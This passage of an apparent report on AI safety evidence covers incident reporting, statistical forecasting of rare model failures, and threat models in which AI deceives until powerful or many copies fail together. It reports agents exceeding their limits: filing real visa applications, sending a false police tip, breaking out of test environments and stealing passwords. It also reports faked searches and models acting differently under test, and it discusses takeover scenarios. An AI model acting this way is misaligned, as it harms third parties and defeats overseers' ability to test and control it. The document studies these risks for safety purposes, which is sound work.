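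These cases included the 20 visa applications on the State Department's website. The model filed one in May and the other 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The first application was a precursor, and if Anthropic had caught it and blocked the site in May, the model could not have filed the rest.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police in July came from another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and concerned an unsolved killing. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic did not detect the tip until late September, and Hoefer reports that the police criticised the delay.

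Both cases suggest that the reporting fraction for such events is close to zero unless the developer looks for them. The State Department received incomplete forms, and the police a false anonymous tip. Neither had much reason to suspect that an AI model was involved, so neither could have reported an AI incident.

The police tip also shows how much a search's results depend on what it is designed to find. On 9 September, about two months after the tip and some weeks before detecting it, Anthropic announced that its search of 481 million transcripts had found "no others as serious". The search may not have included the records of the tip, or it may have missed the web form submission because it was designed to find break-ins. In either case, the result did not rule out other incidents.

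The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that companies have an incentive not to look for incidents, because reporting duties begin when a company knows about an incident and finding out can be expensive. It suggests that a law could reduce this incentive by requiring companies to search their logs and state how many records they covered.

### Clear warnings, or clear only in hindsight?

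People who favour more reporting can point out that the expected precursors appeared. Agents communicated without permission and reached the internet weeks before they attacked anyone, and staff saw both. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the company's account, argues that nobody should have needed hindsight to take this seriously. It also notes that OpenAI wrote in its summary that early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, but wrote in the technical report that they "could have".

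The less demanding wording has some merit, because a person who saw one message in May could not have foreseen the whole combination of causes. OpenAI attributes the break-in to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages that drew other agents in. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group.

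OpenAI has also said that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But its engineers improved those monitors after studying this incident, so this is weak evidence that they would give early warning of the next one. The later studies of rofecoxib were also done with hindsight.

Anthropic's incidents show that the next failure can look different from the last. Each involved a single agent, which used no message board and did not need to break out because its connection was already open. A monitor designed to detect messages between agents would have missed all four. But the earlier stages were similar. OpenAI's agents had tasks they could not solve, several of Anthropic's models could not reach their fictional targets, and the visa form failed to load. In each case, the agent looked for a solution outside its limits instead of stopping. "An agent could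 not do its task and went out of bounds" therefore describes the precursor better than "agents used a message board", and a reporting form could include a question about it.

Agents get stuck all the time, and most of these failures presumably end with a wrong answer or an error message. Judging how informative the June alert was would require knowing how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff had received and how many had proved harmless. No developer appears to have published these figures. The closest comparison is Anthropic's September search, whose first pass flagged about 1.3 million transcripts for every run that contained a break-in. But that pass was a crude filter for web addresses, and no person had to respond to each result.

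Without knowing what share of such alerts precede a break-in that a pause would prevent, we can't tell whether stopping the test would have been a sensible policy or a lucky guess. Suppose a pause costs $50,000 in lost work and a break-in costs $20 million. Stopping after every such alert is then worthwhile if the share is more than one in 400. If it were one in 20, the June decision to continue would look very poor, but if it were one in 10,000, the staff would have been right to continue on those costs, and the company would have needed a better alarm. If the possible disaster were larger, stopping would be justified at an even lower share.

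OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts, and staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, responders had already confirmed that the message board was real, so this rule would probably have stopped the test if someone had classed the alert as severe. If false alarms force staff to halt important work several times a week, they will be under pressure to class fewer alerts as severe, which would weaken the rule.

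OpenAI may already be able to settle part of the argument, because after the break-in it reviewed millions of past runs for the same kinds of behaviour. It could publish how many of those runs contained a forbidden message or connection, how many of these had triggered an alert, and how many had led to anything worse.

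## Forecasting rare model behaviour from tests

Incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong in use, but a developer can try to estimate beforehand, from a limited test, how often a known bad behaviour will appear across millions of uses. Testers have an advantage over people who analyse reports because they know exactly how many chances the model had to fail.

### Why counting failures is not enough

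The obvious method is to run the model many times and count the failures. Suppose the true failure rate is one in 10,000 and a tester runs 50 trials. The chance of seeing no failure is 0.9999^50, or 99.5%. By the rule of three, 50 trials without a failure show only that the rate is below about 6%. The tester would need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) gave three small language models a repetitive job with a tool that failed at rates from one use in five to one in 10,000, and measured how fully the models explained each failure. At the three lowest rates, none of the 90 runs of 50 trials contained a failure. In an early version of the analysis, the models' explanations seemed to shrink sharply at these rates because there were no failures to explain.

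Safety tests often ask a model many questions but collect only one or a few answers to each. This can mislead because a model chooses its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently next time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the likeliest word at each step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

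Some of that increase may come from mistakes by the AI model that graded the answers, though it probably flagged far fewer than one in 10,000 harmless answers. At that rate, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if every answer were safe. When it graded answers from another model, Olmo-3-7B, it flagged at least one for only 18% of the requests.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

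*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to make forecasts from these small probabilities. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour. If a developer tests 1,000 queries and sees no bad answer, the test still yields 1,000 elicitation probabilities, some higher than others. A larger set of queries will usually include some with higher probabilities than any in the test, and the method forecasts how much higher.

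First, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −ln(−ln p)

They then rank the scores and fit a straight line to the ten highest:

score that one query in n reaches = c + d × ln n

The fit determines the constants c and d. Extending the line gives the highest score to expect in a larger set of queries, and p = exp(−exp(−score)) converts that score back into a probability.

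The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. For many kinds of data, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the relation is nearly a straight line at the top end. Elicitation probabilities are not guaranteed to follow this pattern, so the main support for the method is how accurate its forecasts prove to be.

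Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000 and the tenth highest is one in a million. One query in 1,000 then reaches the highest probability and one in 100 reaches the tenth highest, which gives the first two rows below. Fitting a line through these two points, rather than all of the top ten, keeps the arithmetic short.

| Number of queries | Highest score to expect | Elicitation probability | Basis |
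|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The score rises by about 0.41 with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. Among 100,000 queries, the worst would produce the behaviour about one time in 60, although no query in the test came close to that rate. If users sent each of the 100,000 queries once, the chance of at least one bad answer would be higher, roughly one in eight, because many other queries add a little risk.

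The forecast is sensitive to the few highest probabilities in the test. If the highest had been one in 30,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been one in 310 instead of one in 60. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They used an AI model to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. In most experiments, the behaviour was a specific harmful sentence or a key word in it. They could calculate how likely such a sentence was from the model's word probabilities, without sampling thousands of answers.

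The researchers based forecasts on sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. For the chance of at least one bad answer, they used sets of up to 500,000, drawing some queries more than once. They also tried a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

| Forecast | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, bell curve |
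|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Factor of 50 | Factor of 240 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer | Factor of 20 | Factor of 330 |

Although the average error was a factor of 50, 72% of forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. In larger tests, with 1,000 queries, the typical error fell to a factor of between 15 and 30.

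The direction of the errors also matters, since a developer who relies on an underestimate can end up releasing a dangerous model. The line through the top ten underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

Testing for one specific sentence misses other wordings of the same dangerous information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers therefore sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained the key word. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. However, the largest set contained 10,000 queries, and a key word can also appear in a safety warning.

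They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere, given different instructions about its role. These forecasts were fairly accurate too, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and its answers are weak evidence of what an agent would do with access to real computers.

All of these experiments are far smaller than real use, which runs to billions of queries a day. Extending the line from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

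### Making the rare answer common

When a behaviour can take many forms, measuring its elicitation probability by repeated sampling is slow. Importance sampling can be much faster. Researchers alter the model so that it misbehaves often, sample answers from the altered version, and correct for the alteration. A language model assigns a probability to every word it writes, so they can calculate how likely each answer was under both versions:

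weight of a bad answer = probability under the original ÷ probability under the altered version

estimated failure rate = sum of the weights ÷ number of samples

Suppose the altered version gives 100 bad answers in 1,000 samples, and each is 100,000 times as likely as it would be under the original. Each bad answer then gets a weight of 1/100,000. The weights add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 samples gives an estimated failure rate of one in a million for the original. Sampling the original directly would require about three million answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

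Angell and colleagues shifted their models' internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples but used only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. They estimated that a request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender would get a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 about five times in a trillion. For a reworded version, the estimate was 1.5 times in 1,000. Direct sampling can check the second estimate but not the first, because 10,000 samples are too few to distinguish a rate of five in a trillion from one in a million.

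These estimates can feed into extreme-value forecasts. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But the split was random, so both groups probably contained versions of the same requests. The study is therefore a better test of predicting how a model responds to new wordings than to new requests.

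### Down to one in a billion

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested importance sampling on much rarer events. The researchers trained the altered version to produce the event, with a penalty that kept it close to the original. Most of their 319 events were simple, such as a particular word appearing in the next 50 tokens (words or parts of words) after "Once upon a time". Because the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, the researchers could calculate the true rate accurately, down to about one in a billion, without waiting for the word to appear.

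The experiments on GPT-2 Small, an early and very small language model, covered events with rates between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. The method needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true rate 95% of the time, while direct sampling needed 92 million. Even including the compute for training the altered version, the method used about 950 times less compute. The savings were much smaller for events that required three words in any order, at most a factor of 11, although those events were also less rare.

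Importance sampling can fail without any visible sign. Suppose an agent leaks a secret file once in a million tasks. Nine in ten leaks happen by email, and the rest happen when the agent uploads the file to a website. If the altered version of the agent used for sampling learns only to upload files, the estimate will be near one in 10 million, and every sample will seem consistent with it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that every route to a failure has been found. They could detect such errors because they knew the true rates, but nobody knows the true rate of a realistic failure.

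*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique for simulating rare molecular events to study how often TinyStories-8M, a tiny model that writes children's stories, produces text that is very hard to read. The method starts with a finished text, cuts it at some point and has the model write a new ending. It then keeps or rejects the change by a rule that favours extreme results, gradually strengthens that preference, and finally corrects for it.

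The researchers compared their results with 4.2 million stories sampled directly. Beyond the range of those stories, they could check only whether the estimates stabilised as the simulation ran longer. Some of the most extreme estimates still changed by nearly their own size when they doubled the number of steps. The method also needs a score that rises gradually as a text approaches the rare event, as reading difficulty does. An event like "the agent deleted the database" doesn't provide such a score.

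When Yang and colleagues tried the Nottingham method on their own events, it found none with a rate below about one in 100,000. They had limited its computing budget, so a longer run might have found rarer ones.

An estimate of zero is particularly dangerous because it looks like proof of safety. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods for estimating how often random inputs lead small models to a particular output. Some methods often returned zero for the rarest outputs. Which of the other methods performed best depended on the penalty for underestimates, and a method that tended to guess too high could perform best when the penalty was severe. A developer looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer that method, even though it would raise more false alarms.

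| Method | What it estimates | How researchers checked it | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | The riskiest queries in a larger set | Against up to 90,000 queries | Millions of queries or more |
| Angell and colleagues | The chance of a harmful answer to one query | Against 10,000 direct samples per query | Rates well below 1 in 10,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | The chance of a defined event after one prompt | Against calculated rates down to about 1 in a billion | Realistic failures |
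| Dorman and colleagues | How often a text's score is extreme, for one prompt | Against 4.2 million direct samples | Scores too extreme for direct sampling to reach |

### Forecasts checked against real use

All four methods assume that the test queries resemble what users will send. OpenAI tested a more direct approach. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. They used the share of bad answers as their forecast, then measured the same behaviour in real conversations after the release.

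Across several releases, the forecasts were right about the direction of change 84% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A mismatch between the test software and the real product caused most of the error. Without that mismatch, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

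Older conversations also gave useful forecasts. Forecasts based on public chats from 2023 and 2024 had a typical error of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. Ordinary use therefore seems to change slowly enough for this kind of forecast to work. This result doesn't cover attackers who keep changing a request until it works, or models that recognise a test and behave differently in it.

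A new model still needs a new estimate. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. But the largest changes came with new models, and calculator hacking first appeared in a new model, GPT-5.1. An estimate from an old model is therefore least reliable for behaviours that are new or have changed sharply, which are the ones a developer most needs to discover.

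### Behaviours that nobody has named

The extreme-value and importance-sampling methods need someone to define the behaviour first. Williams and colleagues partly avoid this by having an automated reviewer look through the simulated answers for new kinds of misbehaviour. They report that the reviewer would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one, and they ran the check after the release.

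An automated reviewer also can't find a failure that never appears in the sample. As Williams and colleagues point out, a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Its chance of appearing is about 10%.

### Long tasks and agents that share discoveries

Software agents are harder to forecast than chatbots. One task may involve hundreds of actions, and the results depend on files and websites outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

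Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The imitator had access to the original session, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool responses. A third model did no better than chance at picking the real session from a pair. But the comparison covered only the last turn of each session, so it does not show that an agent would behave the same way throughout a long task as it would with real tools.

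A realistic simulation of one agent can also miss what happens when several interact. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 agents, each with a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its test environment. If the agents work separately, about one will get out. If they share a message board, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, the first to succeed can post how it got out, and hundreds may follow. A test of single agents could measure that chance exactly and still underestimate the number of escapes several hundredfold. To forecast the July break-in, OpenAI would have had to test whole groups of agents, and each group would have counted as one trial.

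### Using tests and reports together

Tests and incident reports have different weaknesses.

| | Incident reports | Forecasts from tests |
|---|---|---|
| Can they reveal an unexpected behaviour? | Yes, if someone notices it | Only if it appears in the sample and someone looks for surprises |
| Is the exposure known? | Often not | Yes |
| Do they cover real users, tools and attackers? | Yes | Only as far as the test reproduces them |
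| Are they available before release? | Only for earlier models | Yes |
| What is the main source of error? | Most failures go unreported | The test differs from real use |

Developers can use incident reports to decide what to test. If Anthropic had caught its model's first real visa application in May 2026, its staff could have written several hundred tasks in which a practice page fails and the model can access the real one. They would have learned whether the model made a real application in one in five such tasks or one in 500, which they could not learn from a single case.

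Tests can also help estimate the reporting fraction. If the failure rate estimated from tests is one in a million, and people give the model a billion tasks, about 1,000 failures should occur. If 30 reports arrive, the reporting fraction is about 3%. If the forecast is off by a factor of ten in either direction, the fraction could be anywhere from 0.3% to 30%, which is still better than no estimate. If 3,000 genuine reports arrive instead, the forecast was too low by a factor of at least three, and the developer should find out how the test differed from real use.

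Users may report the rarest failures before tests find them. Even if users reported only 6% of cases, a one-in-10-million failure could produce several reports in a billion conversations, provided users recognised it. Those reports would also make the failure's rate easier to measure, because the method of Angell and colleagues requires examples of a harmful behaviour to build a model that produces it often.

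## Failures that would leave no earlier reports

Tests and incident reports can warn of a catastrophe only if something related to it goes wrong first. Several writers give different reasons why an AI catastrophe might come without any such event, or without one that anybody records. A system might behave well until nobody could stop it, or a danger might appear only above a certain level of ability. Many copies of one model might fail together after years of good behaviour. Harm might build up so slowly that there is never an event to report.

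### A system that behaves well until it has power

Some AI safety researchers say that alignment, the task of giving AI systems the aims their developers intend, must succeed on the "first critical try". In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) ties the phrase to the moment when an AI system first gains a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. From then on, people's safety depends on the system's motives, because it is no longer too weak to do so.

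Carlsmith also shows that the phrase proves less than it seems to. The first sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try if the water might contain poison, but nobody worries, because poison is so unlikely. Engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt by learning from similar but safer work. The argument therefore depends on whether an AI system's behaviour while people control it is a good guide to its behaviour once they don't.

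Karnofsky (2022) suggests in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* that an AI system that aimed to avoid being shut down might pass every test until it had a real chance to take control. He compares this to King Lear, who learned what his two flattering daughters thought of him only after he had given them his kingdom and had no power left. Volkswagen sold cars whose software recognised emissions tests, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught this because they could test the cars on ordinary roads and work out what the software did. Both methods are harder to use on AI systems, because nobody should give an AI system a real opportunity to seize power as a test, and researchers understand only part of what happens inside a neural network.

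The usual reply is that weaker systems would attempt the same thing clumsily. A system with dangerous aims and poor judgement would probably act too soon, and people would catch it and learn from it. Heavy use strengthens this reply. Suppose a model conceals its aims but reveals them by mistake once in a million conversations. Over a billion conversations, it would make about 1,000 such mistakes, and even if people reported only 6% of them, there would be about 60 reports. At that scale, a model would have to conceal its aims almost perfectly to produce no reports.

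The reply has two weaknesses. Some of those 60 reports may look like ordinary errors, and a system that acquires dangerous aims only after it becomes good at hiding them may never make a clumsy attempt.

Developers could also remove the clumsy stage themselves, because training away every reported failure could eliminate a danger's precursors but not the danger. If reports of deception fall after a developer trains a model not to deceive, the model may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when people would catch it. Karnofsky compares this problem to the case of the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times while many rivals failed drug tests, and who turned out to have run a very sophisticated doping operation.

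Tests are less informative if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. In 2026, developers and outside testers reported that leading models often wrote during safety tests that they might be in one. A model may behave the same way whatever it believes, so this evaluation awareness is not by itself evidence of concealment. A model may also be wrong about its situation, as when one of Anthropic's models broke into a real organisation's systems after repeatedly writing that its surroundings were a simulation.

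To find out whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior, testers have to compare runs where it suspects a test with runs where it doesn't. Suppose a model mentions a test in 90% of runs and breaks a rule in 1% of those. If it also breaks the rule in 1% of the other runs, awareness makes no visible difference. If it breaks the rule in 10% of them, the overall rate in testing is 1.9%, but the rate in real use could be close to 10%. This comparison can mislead, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it, and the runs that seem most real may also contain the hardest tasks.

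### A danger that begins above a threshold

Even a system that conceals nothing may leave no early reports of serious harm if it can't do such harm until late in its development. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. They also expect a superintelligent system to avoid mistakes that would let people shut it down in time. Any disaster that people survived would then almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if terrorists used a chatbot to help make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

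Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, offers a mathematical version of a threshold. Some quantity α, such as computing power or autonomy, varies at random. The loss Y depends on whether α reaches a critical value:

Y = 0 if α is below the critical value

Y = g(x) if α is at or above it

Here x is the state the system jumps to, and g converts that state into a loss. If x is very large just above the threshold, records from below the threshold will contain no losses, however many are collected, and the chance of disaster is the chance of crossing the threshold.

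This is theory, without data from AI systems, and the paper's worked example is milder than its premise. In the example, x grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold, so the loss starts near zero. If the loss is proportional to x, going one ten-thousandth of a given distance past the threshold causes 1% of the loss from going the whole distance. A system that crossed the threshold slowly would cause small losses first, though they would grow very quickly.

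Even if an AI's abilities improve gradually, the chance of disaster can also rise abruptly. Suppose an AI agent could seize control of a large computer network only by completing 100 steps without a mistake.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 100 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

Someone who waited for a successful attempt would probably see none at the first level of ability and might see one soon after the agent reached the second, but measuring the individual steps would show steady improvement. With a 90% chance of success at each step, an agent that tried would fail at about the tenth step on average, and the first nine would leave traces in the logs. Gradual progress can provide a warning, but only if the agent tries while it is weak or testers ask it to attempt the steps.

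Developers already rely on progress being gradual. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. According to the review, the company assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, any model it develops before the next regular test will stay below the dangerous level. The reviewers object that the company is actively trying to improve some of the abilities that would make a model dangerous, because those abilities also make it more useful. They want the safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

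Karnofsky made a related point in 2022. Researchers then had hardly any AI systems that deceived their supervisors, so their work was like studying human medicine on laboratory mice. He expected this difficulty to be temporary but worried that companies might be deploying very capable systems everywhere by the time it eased. Researchers now have agents that cheat, hide evidence and break out of test environments, so they can study some of these problems directly.

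Lessons from weaker systems may still apply to stronger ones. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* accepts that conditions after the critical point will differ, but notes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A difference between two situations doesn't necessarily matter. For AI, the relevant difference is that a system might have a real chance to take control for the first time. That is a larger change than a move to Australia, but nobody has shown that it must change how the system behaves.

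In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the idea of a sudden superintelligence. They distinguish a system's abilities from its power over the world, and they expect companies and governments to hand over power slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Failures would then have years to show up. This argument depends on AI systems getting power only when people give it to them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took access that nobody had granted, which counts somewhat against the argument, although stealing passwords is far from taking control of a country.

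### Many copies that fail together

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Their years of reliable service gave almost no warning of the danger, because the fault arrived with the update. Similarly, in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million.

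*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) uses both cases to dispute DeepMind's claim that an AI system would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. In both accidents, ordinary controls failed to stop a change that had access to important systems, and neither involved stealth. Knight Capital's losses came far too quickly for a report about the first few minutes to have helped.

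Copies of an AI model share the same learned weights, so the right trigger could cause all of them to fail at once. Statisticians have a standard way to discount observations that are not independent:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation between their failures, from 0 if they fail independently to 1 if they always fail together. Suppose a million copies each perform one task without a failure. If their failures are independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about three in a million. If ρ is 0.01, the million copies provide only as much evidence as about 100 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 3%. Adding more copies barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 100 here. Nobody knows the value of ρ for a failure that has never happened, and it may be much higher than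 the value for everyday mistakes.

AI agents could act together without communicating. Carlsmith suggests that a war or natural disaster could make seizing power more attractive to many agents at once. One agent's visible attempt could also set off others, either because people's response to it would weaken the other agents' position or because those agents expected to share in its success. Whether reports are useful then depends on timing. If two agents escape six months apart, people may regain control after the first and prepare for the second, but if the escapes happen within days of each other, a report on the first may come too late.

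Different AI agents could be used to watch one another, which is a natural defence but makes people depend on those agents. Carlsmith thinks people could plausibly prevent any single agent from becoming strong enough to take over, but may need other powerful agents to do so. Those agents might then be able to take over as a group. Keeping them from communicating would make a coordinated attempt harder, but they could still respond separately to the same crisis.

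Correlation also helps, because one failure reveals something about every copy. If one agent disables a safeguard, its developer can rerun the same model under the same conditions, find out how often it does this, and change all the copies at once. So although shared weights make a clean record weaker evidence of safety, they also make a single credible warning more valuable.

### Harm with no event to report

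The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), contrasts a single decisive takeover with risks that accumulate. Manipulation, cyberattacks, job losses and other harms could gradually weaken a society until it collapsed under a shock it would once have survived. People might report many of these harms, but no single report would look like a precursor to collapse. An incident database would probably list a fraudulent video and a failed power company under different headings, even if both had reduced the same country's ability to cope with a crisis.

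*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that requires neither a shock nor an AI system that attacks anyone. Governments and companies consider people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to serve human interests, and people have less power to make them do so. When a company replaces its accountants with software or a government uses AI to draft its regulations, no accident has occurred. No incident-reporting law would cover either decision, so the expected number of reports is zero even if every company complies.

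If human influence over such institutions fell by 2% a year, it would halve in about 34 years without any one year standing out. Regular measurements would reveal the decline better than reports, much as a trial revealed the danger of rofecoxib when individual heart attacks looked ordinary. A government could track the share of national income that goes to workers, or how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendations. These measures would be hard to interpret, though. If officials rarely overruled the system, they might have stopped thinking for themselves, or its recommendations might be good.

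The main reply is that slow harm leaves time to correct it. People have often responded to gradual problems, such as air pollution, without waiting for one decisive accident. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that, as the process continues, voters and workers lose the leverage they would need to reverse it. Their argument is mostly theoretical, and no one has yet shown that AI has caused such a loss of influence across a society.

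There is better evidence that people get used to gradual change. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay, traces the growing use of armed machines, from drones that dropped tear gas in 2018 to an assault in Ukraine in April 2026 that captured a position using only unmanned vehicles. None of these steps caused a worldwide reaction, although any of them might have seemed shocking a decade earlier. This suggests that a serious change can happen in public without anyone treating it as a warning, though it doesn't show that the machines are out of control.

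### Smoke without a fire alarm

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) examines why people may not act on a sign they can all see. In a 1968 experiment, researchers let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but that it lets everyone leave without looking foolish.

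The essay is about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It predicts that signs will appear but that experts will always be able to dispute them. Experts can misjudge even their own progress. In 1901 Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he helped achieve it. Incidents can be disputed too, because a developer can nearly always describe an alarming one as a software fault or an odd result of an artificial test.

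People can create an alarm by agreeing beforehand what will count as one. A reader pointed out in a comment below the essay that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. OpenAI's new rule of pausing after a severe alert works on the same principle, because no one person has to risk embarrassment by stopping the work. The rule won't help if the danger takes a form that OpenAI did not foresee.

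Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even a clear disaster would produce the right response. After COVID-19, researchers continued to make viruses more dangerous in laboratories, although experts had not ruled out a laboratory accident as the cause of the pandemic. After a fire killed the Apollo 1 crew, NASA engineers identified the probable causes and redesigned the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies instead mostly retrain a model until its misbehaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong.

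That contrast is overstated. In its experiment on cheating, Anthropic traced a model's wider misbehaviour partly to its training instructions, though this explanation was much less complete than NASA's explanation of the fire.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* argues that a disaster would change policy only if people found it sudden and shocking, saw that AI was involved, and turned against further AI development instead of demanding more AI for protection. A suitable policy would also have to be ready. By these criteria, a pandemic that someone caused with AI's help could fail as a warning, because investigators might never discover AI's role and governments would want AI to help develop vaccines. The essay sets a high bar for success because it supports an immediate halt to making general AI more capable. Better screening of DNA orders after such a pandemic could save many lives,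 but the essay would count it as a distraction from the halt.

### What a clean record would prove

Suppose someone initially thinks a course of AI development has a 60% chance of being safe, a 30% chance of being dangerous in a way that would produce warnings, and a 10% chance of being dangerous in a way that would not. Several years then pass without a warning. Assume that this was certain to happen if development is safe. If development is dangerous in a way likely to produce warnings, the chance of seeing none was 10%. If the danger is hidden, the chance was 95%, since even a well-hidden danger might produce a warning.

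Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of a clean record, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 100%.

| Possibility | Starting probability | Chance of a clean record | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60% | 100% | 0.600 | 83% |
| Dangerous, with warnings | 30% | 10% | 0.030 | 4% |
| Dangerous, without warnings | 10% | 95% | 0.095 | 13% |
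| All | 100% | | 0.725 | 100% |

The total probability of danger falls from 40% to about 17%, so the clean record is evidence of safety. But the hidden kind now makes up about three quarters of the remaining danger, up from a quarter. Its probability has risen slightly, from 10% to 13%, because the clean record makes the other kind much less likely.

Waiting longer would help less and less. A second clean period, with the same chances, would reduce the total danger only from 17% to about 13%, and nearly all of the remaining danger would be hidden. Someone who initially put 1% on hidden danger and 69% on safety would put the total danger at about 5% after the first period. Someone who initially put 30% on hidden danger and 40% on safety would put it at 44%. People who disagree about whether to wait for evidence before regulating may therefore still disagree after years without a disaster.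 To narrow the gap, they would need evidence that doesn't depend on incidents, such as a reliable way to read a model's aims from its internal workings.

### The actual record is not clean

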